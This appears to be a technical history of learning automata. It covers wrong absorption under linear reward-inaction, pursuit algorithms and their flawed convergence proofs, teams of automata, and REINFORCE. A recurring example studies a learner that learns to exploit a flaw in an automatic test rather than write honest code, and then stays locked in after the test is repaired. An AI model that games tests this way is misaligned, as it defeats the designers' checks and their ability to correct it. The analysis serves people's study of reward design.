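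If both reward probabilities change by the same factor, the probability of wrong absorption stays the same. In the equation for h, the terms for trials without reward drop out, leaving

[d1p + d2(1 − p)] h(p) = d1p h(p + λ(1 − p)) + d2(1 − p) h((1 − λ)p),

and multiplying d1 and d2 by a common factor multiplies both sides equally. Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 therefore carry the same risk as 0.4 and 0.3, or 0.08 and 0.06. The reason is that unrewarded trials leave no trace, so all that matters is which action the next reward comes from, and that depends only on the ratio. With 0.08 and 0.06, the automaton simply needs ten times as many trials.

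Lowering both reward probabilities by 0.4, from 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.4 and 0.2, hampered Tsetlin's automaton. The same change helps linear reward-inaction, because the ratio between the probabilities rises from 4/3 to 2. By Norman's bounds, with a step size of 0.1, the probability of locking onto the worse action falls from about 5% to between 0.03% and 0.19%. A stricter test that takes the same number of percentage points off every action's pass rate therefore helps this learner find the best action, as long as that action still sometimes passes. A more lenient test makes the best action harder to find, as do mistaken rewards that raise both probabilities by the same amount.

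### The price of a small step

A smaller step makes the automaton less likely to lock onto the worse action, but the automaton also keeps taking that action for longer. In the 0.8/0.6 example, a successful run of the averaged rule takes the worse action on about 3.5/λ trials, where λ is the step size. It therefore loses about 0.7/λ rewards, or roughly 7 for a step of 0.1 and 70 for a step of 0.01.

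The cost of wrong absorption, by contrast, never stops growing. Statisticians measure it by *regret*, the difference between the reward from always taking the best action and the reward the learner expects to earn. Kaelbling and colleagues remarked in 1996 that there was no literature on the regret of linear reward-inaction. Gadat, Panloup and Saadane (2015), in *Regret bounds for Narendra-Shapiro bandit algorithms*, supply the basic fact. If a rule has a positive chance of wrong absorption, its regret after n trials eventually grows at least as fast as

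(d1 − d2) × (probability of wrong absorption) × n.

The best rules for this problem keep worst-case regret on the order of √n, so a rule that can lock onto the wrong action is not competitive in the long run.

For a step of 0.1 in the example, this works out to about one lost reward per hundred trials, averaged over all runs. The faster automaton's initial saving of some 60 rewards is gone after about 6,000 trials. For a task of a few hundred trials, the faster automaton is the better choice on average. However, the loss falls entirely on the one run in twenty that fails, which loses a fifth of a reward on every trial for as long as it lasts. (Letting the step shrink during the run is another option, but the wrong schedule leaves the automaton just as fallible.)

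### The engineers' version, and what "optimal" meant

Engineers arrived at the same rule independently. In *Use of Stochastic Automata for Parameter Self-Optimization with Multimodal Performance Criteria*, Shapiro and Narendra (1969) sought to tune a control system whose performance, plotted against its settings, had several peaks. A method that climbs the nearest slope can get stuck on a lower peak. Their automaton treated each setting as an action, so it could move to any setting on any trial. They replaced the usual penalties with inaction, which they credited with making the automaton "optimal rather than expedient". They tested the method in simulations, including one in which the automaton controlled a system directly.

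The automaton can jump between distant peaks, but only while their probabilities are not too small. Once it has concentrated on one setting, it is unlikely to try the others again, near or far, so it can still get stuck.

For a few years engineers continued to call rules of this kind optimal. Lakshmivarahan and Thathachar (1972), in *Optimal non-linear reinforcement schemes for stochastic automata*, gave conditions they called necessary and sufficient for optimality. That April, Witten, Viswanathan and colleagues (1972), in *Comments on "Use of Stochastic Automata for Parameter Self-Optimization with Multimodal Performance Criteria"*, extended Shapiro and Narendra's method to graded feedback "without losing optimality". The same issue included a note by two of these researchers, Viswanathan and Narendra, which Narendra and Thathachar cite for the finding that the rule is only ε-optimal. In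 January 1973, Lakshmivarahan's thesis, *Learning Algorithms for stochastic automata*, gave a counterexample to all the supposedly optimal rules in the literature for yes-or-no rewards.

### Absolute expediency

These rules shared absolute expediency, a term the thesis introduced to mean that expected reward rises on every trial. Lakshmivarahan and Thathachar found exactly which rules have this property, within a broad class in which rewards raise the chosen action's probability and penalties lower it. After a reward, the probabilities of all the other actions must shrink by the same fraction, u, and after a penalty they must all grow by the same fraction, v. Both fractions may depend on the current action probabilities. Linear reward-inaction is the case in which u = λ and v = 0.

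With two actions, the same calculation as before gives an expected change in p of

(u + v)(d1 − d2)p(1 − p).

With any number of actions, the expected reward rises on each trial by (u + v) times the variance of the reward probabilities, weighting each action by its current probability. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only when all the actions the automaton might still choose are equally good. Expected reward therefore rises fastest when the automaton divides its choices among actions with very different reward probabilities, and it stops rising when only one action is left.

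Linear reward-penalty fails the condition. After a penalty, it raises the other action's probability by an amount proportional to the probability of the action just taken. When p is high, a penalty on the better action therefore lowers p a lot. In the 0.8/0.6 example, the expected change in p is negative above p = 2/3, so the automaton hovers around 2/3 and never settles.

The condition that makes the expected reward rise also allows the automaton to lock onto the wrong action. Each update multiplies the probability of an unchosen action by 1 − u or 1 + v, so a probability that reaches zero stays there. *Absolutely Expedient Algorithms* (Lakshmivarahan, 1981) describes the corners of the space of action probabilities as the only absorbing states. Each action, including the worst, has a corner where its probability is 1.

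An absolutely expedient automaton also cannot be ergodic. In an ergodic automaton, once the distribution of p has converged, the expected reward stays the same from one trial to the next. Absolute expediency requires it to keep rising unless the automaton is already at a corner. A designer who wants the automaton to explore indefinitely must therefore accept that its expected reward will sometimes fall.

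The guarantee also applies to the average over many runs, not to each run. In the two-action example, an automaton that locks onto the worse action drops from 0.7 rewards per trial to 0.6, which a careful observer might notice. With a third action whose reward probability is 0.1, and all three equally likely at the start, the automaton earns 0.5 at first. A run that locks onto the 0.6 action then improves and levels off, much as a successful run does. An observer who didn't know that 0.8 was available would have no reason to suspect a failure.

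*Absolute Expediency of Q- and S-Model Learning Algorithms* (Lakshmivarahan and Thathachar, 1976) derived necessary and sufficient conditions for absolute expediency in environments that return graded rewards instead of a yes or no. In economics, *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules* (Börgers, Morales and Sarin, 2004) showed that all absolutely expedient rules are related to the replicator dynamics of evolutionary game theory, in which a strategy spreads through a population at a rate proportional to its advantage over the average. The formula λ(d1 − d2)p(1 − p) has the same form, with the action probability in place of the strategy's share of the population. In both cases, a strategy or action that has fallen to zero cannot return, however well it would have done.

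Absolute expediency did not determine how often a rule would converge to the wrong action, so Lakshmivarahan's thesis compared rules by their speed and by bounds on their probability of converging to the right one. At nearly the same speed, nonlinear rules had better bounds than linear ones. One nonlinear rule in Narendra and Thathachar's survey responds to a reward with a step proportional to p(1 − p). The step is largest when the probability p is near 1/2 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, which gives a rarely chosen action more chances to be tried and rewarded.

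## Attempts to prevent wrong absorption: penalties, barriers and reward estimates, 1970s to 2010s

Engineers tried to keep automata from settling permanently on the wrong action by letting penalties change the action probabilities, changing the update rule for probabilities near 0 and 1, and giving the automaton a record of how often each action had been rewarded.

### Letting penalties count

Linear reward-penalty uses the same step λ for penalties as for rewards. The expected change in p is

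λ[c2(1 − p) − c1p],

which is zero at odds of c2/c1. In the 0.8/0.6 example this gives the shares already found, with 67% of trials on the better action and an average reward of 0.733.

Because the expected change is a linear function of p, the average of p over many runs follows this formula exactly. Its distance from two thirds shrinks by a fraction 0.6λ on every trial, whatever the initial value of p. Oommen and Thathachar (1985), in *Multiaction Learning Automata Possessing Ergodicity of the Mean*, identified which nonlinear rules share this property. If such a rule has no built-in preference among the actions, its average shares match those of linear reward-penalty, which are inversely proportional to the penalty probabilities. The nonlinear terms can make p fluctuate less, but they cannot raise the better action's average share.

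A smaller learning step has the same limitation, because p still varies around two thirds. In the example, its standard deviation is about 0.14 with a step of 0.1 and about 0.04 with a step of 0.01. The problem is worse with more actions. Oommen and Thathachar simulated five actions with penalty probabilities from 0.2 to 0.85. By their formula, the best action's share is only about 41%, and the average reward is about 0.59, compared with 0.8 for the best action alone.

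This happens because, near p = 1, a penalty lowers p by nearly λ while a reward raises it by almost nothing. The penalties therefore outweigh the rewards there, even though the better action brings four rewards for every penalty.

If the best action never brings a penalty, the imbalance does no harm. With c1 = 0, the expected change is λc2(1 − p), which stays positive until p = 1, and the automaton converges to the best action in every run. *Stochastic Learning Automata* concentrates on these environments, which it describes as the main case of interest in intelligent control. When a designer rewards work that passes a test, linear reward-penalty still converges to the best action if the test sometimes passes bad work but never fails the best work. If the test fails the best work even occasionally, the automaton keeps choosing other actions some of the time, however long it trains.

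A compromise called linear reward-εpenalty keeps the step λ for rewards and uses a much smaller step, μ, for penalties. The expected change in p becomes

λ(d1 − d2)p(1 − p) + μ[c2(1 − p)² − c1p²].

The first term is the steady pull of linear reward-inaction toward the better action. The second keeps p away from both ends, since it equals μc2 at p = 0 and −μc1 at p = 1. Near p = 1 the two terms balance when the worse action's probability is about

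(μ/λ) × c1/(d1 − d2).

In the example the second factor is 1, so a penalty step one hundredth the size of the reward step leaves the worse action with about 1% of trials, provided both steps are small enough for p to stay near the balance point. Zhang, Granmo and colleagues (2014), in *A formal proof of the ε-optimality of absorbing continuous pursuit algorithms*, list the rule as ε-optimal in all stationary environments. Lakshmivarahan (1981) analysed a wider family of nonlinear reward-penalty rules without absorbing states, using the theory of Markov processes that evolve by small steps.

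The right penalty step depends on the gap between the actions' reward probabilities, which the designer usually does not know. If those probabilities are 0.501 and 0.5, a penalty step one hundredth the size of the reward step leaves p at about 0.53, barely better than choosing at random. A smaller penalty step would raise that value but slow the automaton's recovery when p is near 0, where p rises by only about μc2 per trial.

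### Choosing whether the automaton absorbs

In the 1980s Oommen and others restricted the action probability p to a finite set of values, usually the multiples of 1/N. This made the automata faster, let them work with less precise random numbers, and allowed p to reach 0 or 1 exactly, whereas a continuous rule only approaches them. In the discretised linear reward-inaction rule, a reward for an action raises that action's probability by 1/N, and a penalty changes nothing. Oommen (1986), in *Absorbing and Ergodic Discretized Two-Action Learning Automata*, proved that this rule is absorbing and ε-optimal in all environments.

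The risk of wrong absorption, for which the continuous rule has only upper and lower bounds, now has an exact formula. When p = k/N, a move down is d2(N − k)/(d1k) times as likely as a move up, and multiplying these ratios along the scale produces binomial coefficients. If N is even and p starts at one half, the probability of wrong absorption equals the probability of at least N/2 heads in N − 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability

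d2/(d1 + d2).

The coin's chance of heads is the chance that a reward comes from the worse action when the automaton tries both equally often. The automaton therefore does exactly as well as someone who tries both actions equally often and takes a majority vote of the first N − 1 rewards. In the 0.8/0.6 example, the chance of heads is 3/7, and the risk of absorption at the worse action is 33% for N = 10, 7.6% for N = 100 and about three in a million for N = 1,000. With N = 360 the risk is about 0.3%, similar to that of the continuous rule with a step of 0.05. At these settings, the averaged version of the discretised rule takes about 535 trials to reach p = 1, while the continuous rule takes 460 to reach 0.99.

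The formula also shows a weakness that the continuous rule does not have. If p starts below 3/7, it tends to fall, because every reward moves it by the same amount and the worse action earns more rewards in total. A finer scale makes this failure more likely. From p = 0.4, the automaton locks onto the worse action in about 72% of runs with N = 100 and 97% with N = 1,000. The guarantee holds for an automaton that starts without a preference, but a designer cannot rely on it if the automaton already leans toward the worse action.

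Oommen also studied a rule that ignores rewards and moves p one step away from any action that brings a penalty. On its own this rule is ergodic and only expedient, and in the example it again averages 67%. Oommen then added *artificial barriers*, which stop the automaton for good if p ever reaches 0 or 1, and proved that the result is ε-optimal in every environment. Penalties tend to move p back from either end, so the automaton is unlikely to stop early. It reaches an end by chance, and the end for the better action is much easier to reach. With N = 10 in the example, it stops at the wrong end in only 0.3% of runs and takes about 380 trials on average to stop. With N = 20 it stops at the wrong end in about two runs in a million, but the average rises to about 19,000 trials because p has to move further against the penalties.

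Oommen and Christensen discretised the linear reward-penalty rule in *E-Optimal Discretized Linear Reward-Penalty Learning Automata* (1987). The discretised rule remains ergodic but becomes ε-optimal whenever the best action's penalty probability is below one half. Because p moves in equal steps, a reward near p = 1 now moves it as far as a penalty does, which removes the imbalance that held the continuous rule at 67%. The better action therefore only has to bring more rewards than penalties, as with Tsetlin's automaton. Adding artificial barriers removes that condition. Oommen and Christensen also proved that some discretised reward-penalty automata are both ergodic and ε-optimal in all environments.

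Conversely, a designer can make an absorbing rule ergodic. Hassan and colleagues did this with linear reward-inaction in 2022, for automata that play games against each other. In their version, a reward moves the chosen action's probability toward a maximum such as 0.99 instead of 1, and the other action's probability toward 0.01. They present the change from absorbing to ergodic as new, although Narendra and Thathachar had suggested in 1974 that bounds might keep the action probabilities from reaching the absorbing states.

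Such a floor makes the automaton choose the worse action more often than the floor itself requires. With a floor of 0.01 in the 0.8/0.6 example, p settles around 0.96, so the worse action takes about 4% of trials. Each time the worse action is rewarded, p drops by nearly a full step, while rewards for the better action raise it only slowly toward 0.99. For small floors, the worse action's share is about d1/(d1 − d2) times the floor, or four times the floor in this example.

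### When the reward is corrected late

These choices matter most when the reward changes after the automaton has learned. In the earlier example, the automaton learns to exploit a flaw in an automatic test because the exploit passes 80% of the time and honest code passes 60%. Suppose the designer then repairs most of the flaw, so that the exploit passes only 20% of the time, and expects the automaton to switch to honest code.

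A discretised automaton that has reached an absorbing state never tries honest code again, so correcting the reward has no effect. Continuous linear reward-inaction comes close to the same state. At a 10^−6 probability of choosing honest code, it would take about a million trials to try honest code once, even if the exploit stopped earning rewards. In this example the exploit still earns a reward 20% of the time, and each reward lowers the probability of honest code further. With a step size of 0.01, the chance that the automaton ever tries honest code again is at most about one in 2,000.

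The table compares this with three ergodic rules, all with a reward step of 0.01. Most of the figures come from the averaged version of each rule, and the ergodic rules start from their long-run shares.

| Update rule | Share of the exploit before the repair | Trials after the repair until honest code has a 50% share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward-inaction, honest code at 10^−6 | over 99.99% | almost certainly never |
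| Linear reward-penalty | 67% | about 60 |
| Linear reward-εpenalty, penalty step 0.0001 | 99% | about 900 |
| Linear reward-inaction with a floor of 0.01 | 96% | about 800 |

The rule that recovers fastest also earned the least before the repair. Its poor performance on the proxy reward was an advantage here, because it had kept writing honest code a third of the time. But ergodic rules adapt to a reward that gets worse as readily as to one that gets better. If the flaw had appeared after the automaton settled on honest code, an absorbing rule would have kept writing honest code, while linear reward-penalty would soon have begun to exploit the flaw. A designer's choice of an absorbing learner should therefore depend on whether the early reward or the later one is more trustworthy.

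Narendra and Thathachar also suggested resetting the action probabilities to equal values at regular intervals, if the designer knows roughly how often the environment changes. After each reset the automaton has to learn again, which loses about seven rewards in the original example with a step of 0.1. Each reset also brings a new 5% risk of locking onto the wrong action, but such a mistake lasts only until the next reset. *Stochastic Learning Automata* describes a system that keeps a separate automaton for each state of the environment, but that system needs a signal when the environment changes. A designer who has just repaired a test knows that the environment has changed and could reset the learner by hand.

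### Pursuit: keeping score of every action

The rules so far discard each result once they have used it. In 1972 Lakshmivarahan and Thathachar had proposed estimating the penalty probabilities alongside the usual updates, and in the 1980s Thathachar and P. S. Sastry built a family of *estimator algorithms* on that idea. The best known is the pursuit algorithm. It begins by trying each action a few times and recording the proportion of rewards. Martin and Tilak describe each later trial as follows:

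1. The automaton picks an action at random, using its current action probabilities, and observes whether it brings a reward.
2. It updates its estimate for that action, which is the number of rewards divided by the number of tries. The other estimates stay as they are.
3. It finds the action with the highest estimate, the current favourite.
4. It multiplies every action probability by 1 − λ and adds λ to the favourite's.

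Under pursuit, the action that gains probability need not be the one the automaton has just taken. Suppose the first action has brought 7 rewards in 10 tries and the second 4 in 5, and the automaton now tries the first and receives a reward. Linear reward-inaction would raise p. Pursuit raises the first action's estimate from 0.70 to 0.73 but lowers p, because the second action's estimate is still higher, at 0.80. One lucky or unlucky trial therefore matters much less. Martin and Tilak cite simulations by Thathachar and Sastry in which an estimator algorithm needed about 87% fewer trials than a rule without estimates to reach the same accuracy.

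Estimates improve only with sampling, though, and the automaton samples an action less and less while another is the favourite. If an action has probability 0.5 when it falls behind, and the favourite never changes, the automaton will try it again only 0.5/λ times on average, or 50 times when the step λ is 0.01. With a large step, the automaton may never try the action again.

This can leave a wrong estimate in place permanently. Suppose the automaton starts by trying each action once in the 0.8/0.6 example. In 12% of runs, only the worse action brings a reward, so the estimates are 0 for the better action and 1 for the worse. The worse action's estimate can fall later but never reach 0, so the favourite cannot change until the automaton tries the better action again. With a step of 0.5, there is a 29% chance that it never does, so at least 3.5% of all runs end with an estimate of 0 for an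 action that is rewarded 80% of the time. With a step of 0.1, this failure occurs in about one run in 3,000. More initial tries make it rarer, but its probability stays above zero as long as the step is fixed.

Pursuit therefore trades speed for accuracy, as the older rules do. *A Parameter-Free Learning Automaton Scheme* (2017) reports that the number of trials grows almost linearly with the algorithm's resolution (a finer resolution means smaller steps), while accuracy grows only logarithmically. The designer has to find a workable setting by trial and error.

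Pursuit also responds unevenly to a corrected reward. It can learn that an action it uses has stopped working, but not that one it no longer uses has improved. Suppose an automaton with a step of 0.01 has used the exploit 1,000 times when a repair cuts the exploit's pass rate from 80% to 20%, and the estimate for honest code is 0.6. The old successes keep the exploit's average above 0.6 for another 500 trials. Honest code then becomes the favourite, and its probability passes one half within about 70 trials, even if the automaton has not tried it once since the repair. If the designer had instead left the exploit alone and raised the reward for honest code to 90%, the exploit's estimate would have stayed near 0.8 and the outdated estimate for honest code at 0.6, and the automaton would probably never have detected the improvement.

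### The error in the proofs

For decades, researchers believed they had proved that pursuit is ε-optimal with a small fixed step. In a 2012 journal paper, Martin and Tilak found that the published proofs did not work. Their main example was a 1996 proof by Rajaraman and Sastry, who argued that with a small enough step the automaton will have tried every action many times by some trial T. By their reasoning, the estimates will then very probably be accurate, so the best action will have the highest estimate. The probability of choosing it then rises on every trial and must eventually exceed 1 − ε.

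The mistake is in the words "from then on". The law of large numbers shows that, at any given trial after T, the estimates are in the right order with probability greater than 1 − δ. The last part of the argument depends on a much stronger claim, that with this probability they are in the right order at *every* trial after T. If each day of the year has a 99% chance of being dry and the days are independent, the chance of a completely dry year is less than 3%.

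Martin and Tilak found essentially the same gap in a 2004 paper by Papadimitriou and colleagues. Three earlier papers, one by Thathachar and Sastry and two by Oommen and Lanctôt, contain a slightly different error. They assume that if the estimates are in the right order at one trial, the best action's probability must be close to 1 at that trial, but the order may have been wrong until just before then. Some later authors had copied the faulty arguments word for word into papers on new algorithms.

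Oommen was among those who accepted the correction. In their paper, he, Zhang and their colleagues wrote that the argument had stood for almost three decades, and they credited "Ryan and Omkar", citing them by first name, with finding the error. The theorem could still be true. In many simulations, pursuit with a small fixed step had nearly always settled on the best action, but nobody had a valid proof of why.

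### Two repairs

Martin and Tilak's repair makes the learning step shrink as the trials go on. On trial t the step is

λ_t = 1 − θ^(1/t),

where θ is a constant between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1. For large t this is close to b/t, where b = −ln θ lies between 0 and 1. Even if an action is never the favourite, its probability then falls only in proportion to t^(−b), and these probabilities add up to infinity. The automaton therefore keeps returning to every action.

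Suppose b is 0.5 and an action starts with probability 0.5. On average, the automaton will try that action at least 75 times in the first 10,000 trials and at least 750 times in the first million, even if it never becomes the most likely choice. With a fixed step of 0.01, the average would level off at 50, however long the run.

The rest of the proof uses this sampling to bound the chance of a serious error across all later trials together. After n tries of an action, the chance that its estimate is wrong by more than a given margin is at most e^(−hn), where h depends on the margin. Since n grows roughly like t^(1−b), the chance of a serious error at trial t shrinks so fast that the chances for all trials after T add up to a finite number. For large enough T, that sum is less than δ, so the estimates are in the right order at every trial after T with probability greater than 1 − δ, as the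 earlier proofs had assumed. The published proof bounds only the error in the best action's estimate. A worse action's estimate could also be too high, but the same bound applies to it, so this gap is easy to fix. With a fixed step, the bound on the chance of an error no longer shrinks, so the sum is infinite and the proof fails.

The shrinking step makes the automaton slow to converge. With b = 0.5, even if the best action is the favourite from the first trial, the worse action's probability takes about 1,400 trials to fall from 0.5 to 0.01, compared with about 390 for a fixed step of 0.01. Martin and Tilak suggest keeping the step constant for a set period and then shrinking it. They can also calculate how many trials are enough for a given tolerance, but the result is far too high to be useful. In one set of simulations, over 95% of runs converged in roughly 25 to 250 trials, while the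 theoretical figure was orders of magnitude higher.

Zhang and colleagues kept the step fixed and added an artificial barrier. In their version the automaton updates its action probabilities only after a reward, and when any of them passes a threshold such as 0.99, it jumps to 1 and learning stops. Their proof does not need the estimates to be in the right order forever. Let q be the probability that they are in the right order on a given trial. The expected change in the best action's probability p is then

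λ(q − p) × (average reward),

which is positive whenever q is greater than p. Once the automaton has tried every action often enough, q exceeds the threshold, and p is always below the threshold while learning continues. So p rises on average, and bounds of the kind that Norman used for linear reward-inaction show that the probability of wrong absorption tends to zero with the step. Without the barrier p could overtake q, and the argument would break down.

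The number of tries the theory requires is again conservative. With four actions whose reward probabilities were 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the theory required at least 435 tries of each, or 1,740 trials in all. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite for comparison, the automaton converged after 654 trials on average.

This proof may also have a gap. It uses the same q for every run, regardless of how p has changed so far. But when p is low in a run, it is often because the estimates have been in the wrong order, and they are then less likely than average to be right on the next trial. Zhang and colleagues describe the dependence between the estimates and the action probabilities as the main unsolved problem. In 2014, they also knew of no proof for pursuit with a fixed step and no barrier, the form engineers had used all along. Unlike the version with the barrier, that form can still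 abandon an action that stops being rewarded. Zhang and colleagues rule out the barrier version for environments where the rewards change.

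## From one choice to many: teams of automata, Markov chains and REINFORCE, 1986 to 1997

When an automaton has a single choice to make and fixed reward probabilities, its designer can make absorption into the wrong action as rare as desired by using small enough learning steps. Most tasks involve many choices, though, and the result of each depends on the others. If a separate automaton makes each choice, every automaton's reward probabilities shift as the others learn, and small steps may no longer be enough.

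### One automaton for every state

Suppose a machine is in either good or poor condition on each trial. In poor condition, working it earns 0.5 and repairing it earns 0.2. Repairing it gives a 90% chance that it will be in good condition on the next trial, and working it gives a 10% chance. In good condition, running it hard earns 1 and running it gently earns 0.9. A hard run has a 90% chance of leaving it in poor condition, and a gentle run has a 10% chance.

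This is a *Markov decision process*, in which the chances for the next state depend only on the present state and the action taken. A *policy* gives an action for each state. The four policies have these long-run average rewards per trial:

| | Run gently when good | Run hard when good |
|---|---|---|
| Repair when poor | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Keep working when poor | 0.70 | 0.55 |

A learner that responded only to immediate reward would run the machine hard when it was in good condition and keep working it when it was in poor condition, which is the worst of the four policies.

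Wheeler and Narendra (1986), in *Decentralized learning in finite Markov chains*, assigned a separate automaton to each state. An automaton acts only when the process is in its state, and it has no information about the others. In the version that Vrancx, Tuyls and colleagues (2008) describe in *Switching Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, an automaton receives feedback when the process returns to its state. This feedback is the total reward since the last visit, divided by the number of trials since then. The automaton uses it to update the probability of the action it took on that visit. The 1986 version averaged over all visits to the state instead. Under linear reward-inaction, a fractional reward moves the probabilities by that fraction of a full step.

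Wheeler and Narendra showed that, with small enough steps, the group converges to the policy with the highest long-run average reward. This works because any policy short of the best has at least one state where changing the action in that state alone raises the average. Let J be a policy's average reward and h(s) the extra total reward from starting in state s instead of some reference state. Changing the action in s alone changes the average by

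(new share of trials spent in s) × [r + h′ − J − h(s)],

where r is the immediate reward for the new action and h′ is the average of h over the states that may follow it. For the worst policy in the example, J is 0.55, and h is 0 for poor condition and 0.5 for good. The bracket for repairing is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.55 = 0.1. The machine would then spend half its trials in poor condition, so the average would rise by 0.05, to 0.60.

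Any other policy's advantage over the current one is a weighted average of such brackets, so if none of them is positive, no other policy can do better. A policy that no single automaton can improve is therefore the best, and no inferior policy is a local optimum for the group.

The argument requires the process to be ergodic under every policy, so that it keeps returning to every state. If running the machine hard could destroy it, the automaton for good condition might never receive the feedback that would teach it to run the machine gently. The theorem therefore does not cover irreversible mistakes. It also requires rewards and transition probabilities to be fixed, and the current state to be known so that the right automaton acts.

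In *Decentralized Learning in Finite Markov Chains*, Chang (2009) found that the 1986 convergence proof was incomplete, and gave a condition that preserves the result by guaranteeing a unique best policy. Chang also presented a different algorithm that converges to the best policy with probability one. In both cases, the best policy is the one with the highest average reward over an unlimited future. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that this criterion ignores any reward lost early on, however large.

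In the example, the automata learn to give up immediate reward for later reward, as a planner would, although neither predicts anything or represents the other state. They learn this because the feedback to each automaton covers everything that happens until the process returns to its state.

### Two automata with one reward

The guarantee fails in a problem that looks simpler. Two linear reward-inaction automata each simultaneously choose A or B, and both receive the same reward or penalty. The reward probability is 0.9 if both choose A, 0.6 if both choose B, and 0.1 if they differ.

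Let x and y be their probabilities of choosing A. For the automaton with probability x, the two actions have reward probabilities of

A: 0.9y + 0.1(1 − y) = 0.1 + 0.8y
B: 0.1y + 0.6(1 − y) = 0.6 − 0.5y.

A is better only if 1.3y is greater than 0.5, which means that y must be above 5/13, or about 0.385. The same threshold applies to x from the other automaton's side. The expected changes are

λx(1 − x)(1.3y − 0.5) and λy(1 − y)(1.3x − 0.5).

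If both automata start at 0.5, both probabilities tend to rise, and the pair heads for A. If both start at 0.3, both tend to fall, and the pair heads for B. When the starting points differ, the boundary between the two outcomes in the averaged version of the rule is the curve

x⁵(1 − x)⁸ = y⁵(1 − y)⁸, with x and y on opposite sides of 5/13.

An automaton that starts at 0.5 therefore needs a partner that starts above about 0.28. About a third of the possible pairs of starting probabilities lead to B.

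With a single automaton, a small step reduces the effect of chance, so the automaton follows the average pull toward the better action. Here the average pull itself can lead to the worse outcome, and a small step makes the pair follow it more closely. The table compares very small steps with the largest possible step, λ = 1, where the first reward fixes both choices permanently.

| Both start at | Learning step | Both settle on A | Both settle on B | They settle on different actions |
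|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 0.5 | close to 0 | nearly 100% | almost never | almost never |
| 0.3 | 1 | 19% | 71% | 10% |
| 0.3 | close to 0 | almost never | nearly 100% | almost never |

Starting from 0.3, the crudest learner even averages slightly more rewards per trial in the long run than the most careful one, 0.61 against 0.60.

The pair's expected reward would not reveal the problem, because it rises steadily from about 0.42 to 0.60, just as it would in successful training. Once both have settled on B, if either switched alone, the reward probability would fall from 0.6 to 0.1. Such a combination, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, is called a *Nash equilibrium*. To reach A, both would have to change together, and if they did so gradually, their expected reward would first fall to about 0.41.

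Keeping some exploration does little to help. If each action's probability is kept at 0.01 or above, automata whose probability of choosing A is near that minimum choose it together only about once in 10,000 trials. In that state, A brings a reward about 11% of the time and B about 59%, so the evidence each automaton collects favours B.

Partial credit would help more. Raising the reward for a mismatch from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the threshold from 0.385 to 0.2, and raising it to 0.6 would remove the threshold. These changes don't affect which outcome is best, so reward schemes with the same best outcome can still lead the same learners to different results.

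### Larger teams

The example is a special case of a general result. *Solution of Goore game using modules of stochastic learning automata* (Thathachar and Arvind, 1997) summarises earlier work on linear reward-inaction teams with a common payoff. If the payoffs have a single peak, the team is ε-optimal. If they have several peaks, every outcome that is stable under the averaged rule is a Nash equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

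Their own subject was a game devised by Tsetlin in which any number of players each choose one of two actions. All of them receive the same random reward, whose average depends only on how many chose the first action. The players' task is to arrive at the right number without communicating. In simulations with a single-peaked payoff, Thathachar and Arvind looked for the largest step that produced no wrong convergence in 20 runs:

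| Players | Largest step without an error | Average trials to converge |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 84 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 12,025 |
| 16 | 0.005 | 61,279 |

In a larger group, each player has less influence on the common reward, so the other players' choices are mostly noise to it. The payoffs for neighbouring numbers are also closer together.

Thathachar and Arvind then gave each player 32 copies that shared one action probability and played 32 games before each update. With 16 players, this reduced the number of updates from 61,279 to 1,713. Those updates still required about 55,000 games, so the method greatly reduced learning time but barely reduced the amount of experience needed.

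Other learners get stuck in similar ways. Nowé, Vrancx and De Hauwere (2012), in *Game Theory and Multi-agent RL*, describe experiments in which agents estimated the value of each action and explored less over time. The agents often settled on a "safe" equilibrium because the actions in the best equilibrium earn low rewards while the partner is still trying other actions. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2021) presents an algorithm that provably reaches the best joint policy when the agents have common interests and all observe the state, even though they do not see one another's actions.

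### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, placed these automata in a much larger family. To train neural networks by reward, Williams treated a network as a team of units that each choose an output at random and all receive the same reward. This method, REINFORCE, is the ancestor of the policy-gradient methods that developers now use to train language models.

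Let w be an adjustable parameter, such as a connection weight, and let g(a) be the probability of action a given w. After taking action a and receiving reward r, the learner changes w by

Δw = α(r − b) × ∂ln g(a)/∂w,

where α is a learning rate and b is a *baseline*, a reference level for reward that must not depend on the action just taken. The derivative gives the direction in which w must move to make the action more likely. A reward above the baseline therefore makes the action more likely, and a reward below it makes the action less likely.

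On average this update climbs the slope of expected reward. The derivative of ln g(a) is the derivative of g(a) divided by g(a). When the update is averaged over actions, each term is multiplied by g(a), which cancels the division. With b = 0, this leaves

α × Σ (expected reward for a) × ∂g(a)/∂w,

which is α times the derivative of expected reward. The baseline adds nothing to the average, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and their derivatives therefore sum to 0. The learner follows the slope without ever calculating it.

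Linear reward-inaction comes from a particular choice of parameter and rate. Take two actions, with a = 1 for the first and a = 0 for the second, and let the parameter be p itself. Then

∂ln g(a)/∂p = (a − p)/[p(1 − p)].

Set the baseline to 0 and the rate to λp(1 − p), and the update becomes

Δp = λr(a − p).

When the reward is either 1 or 0, this is exactly the linear reward-inaction rule. The slope of expected reward with respect to p is d1 − d2, so the average change is λ(d1 − d2)p(1 − p), as before.

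Williams's theorem concerns only the average direction of the update, so an algorithm that satisfies it can still converge permanently to the wrong action. Williams noted that linear reward-inaction was one of the few REINFORCE algorithms whose long-run behaviour anyone understood. He conjectured that the others would also usually converge to a local maximum of expected reward, with a small chance of converging to some other point where behaviour had stopped varying.

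The baseline can change this. Suppose the first action always gives a reward of 0.8 and the second always gives 0.6. With a baseline of 0, taking either action makes it more likely, and the learner may converge to the worse one. With a baseline of 0.7, taking the worse action makes it less likely, so every update raises p. With yes-or-no rewards, no fixed baseline can guarantee that every update raises p, because the worse action sometimes brings a reward and the better one sometimes doesn't.

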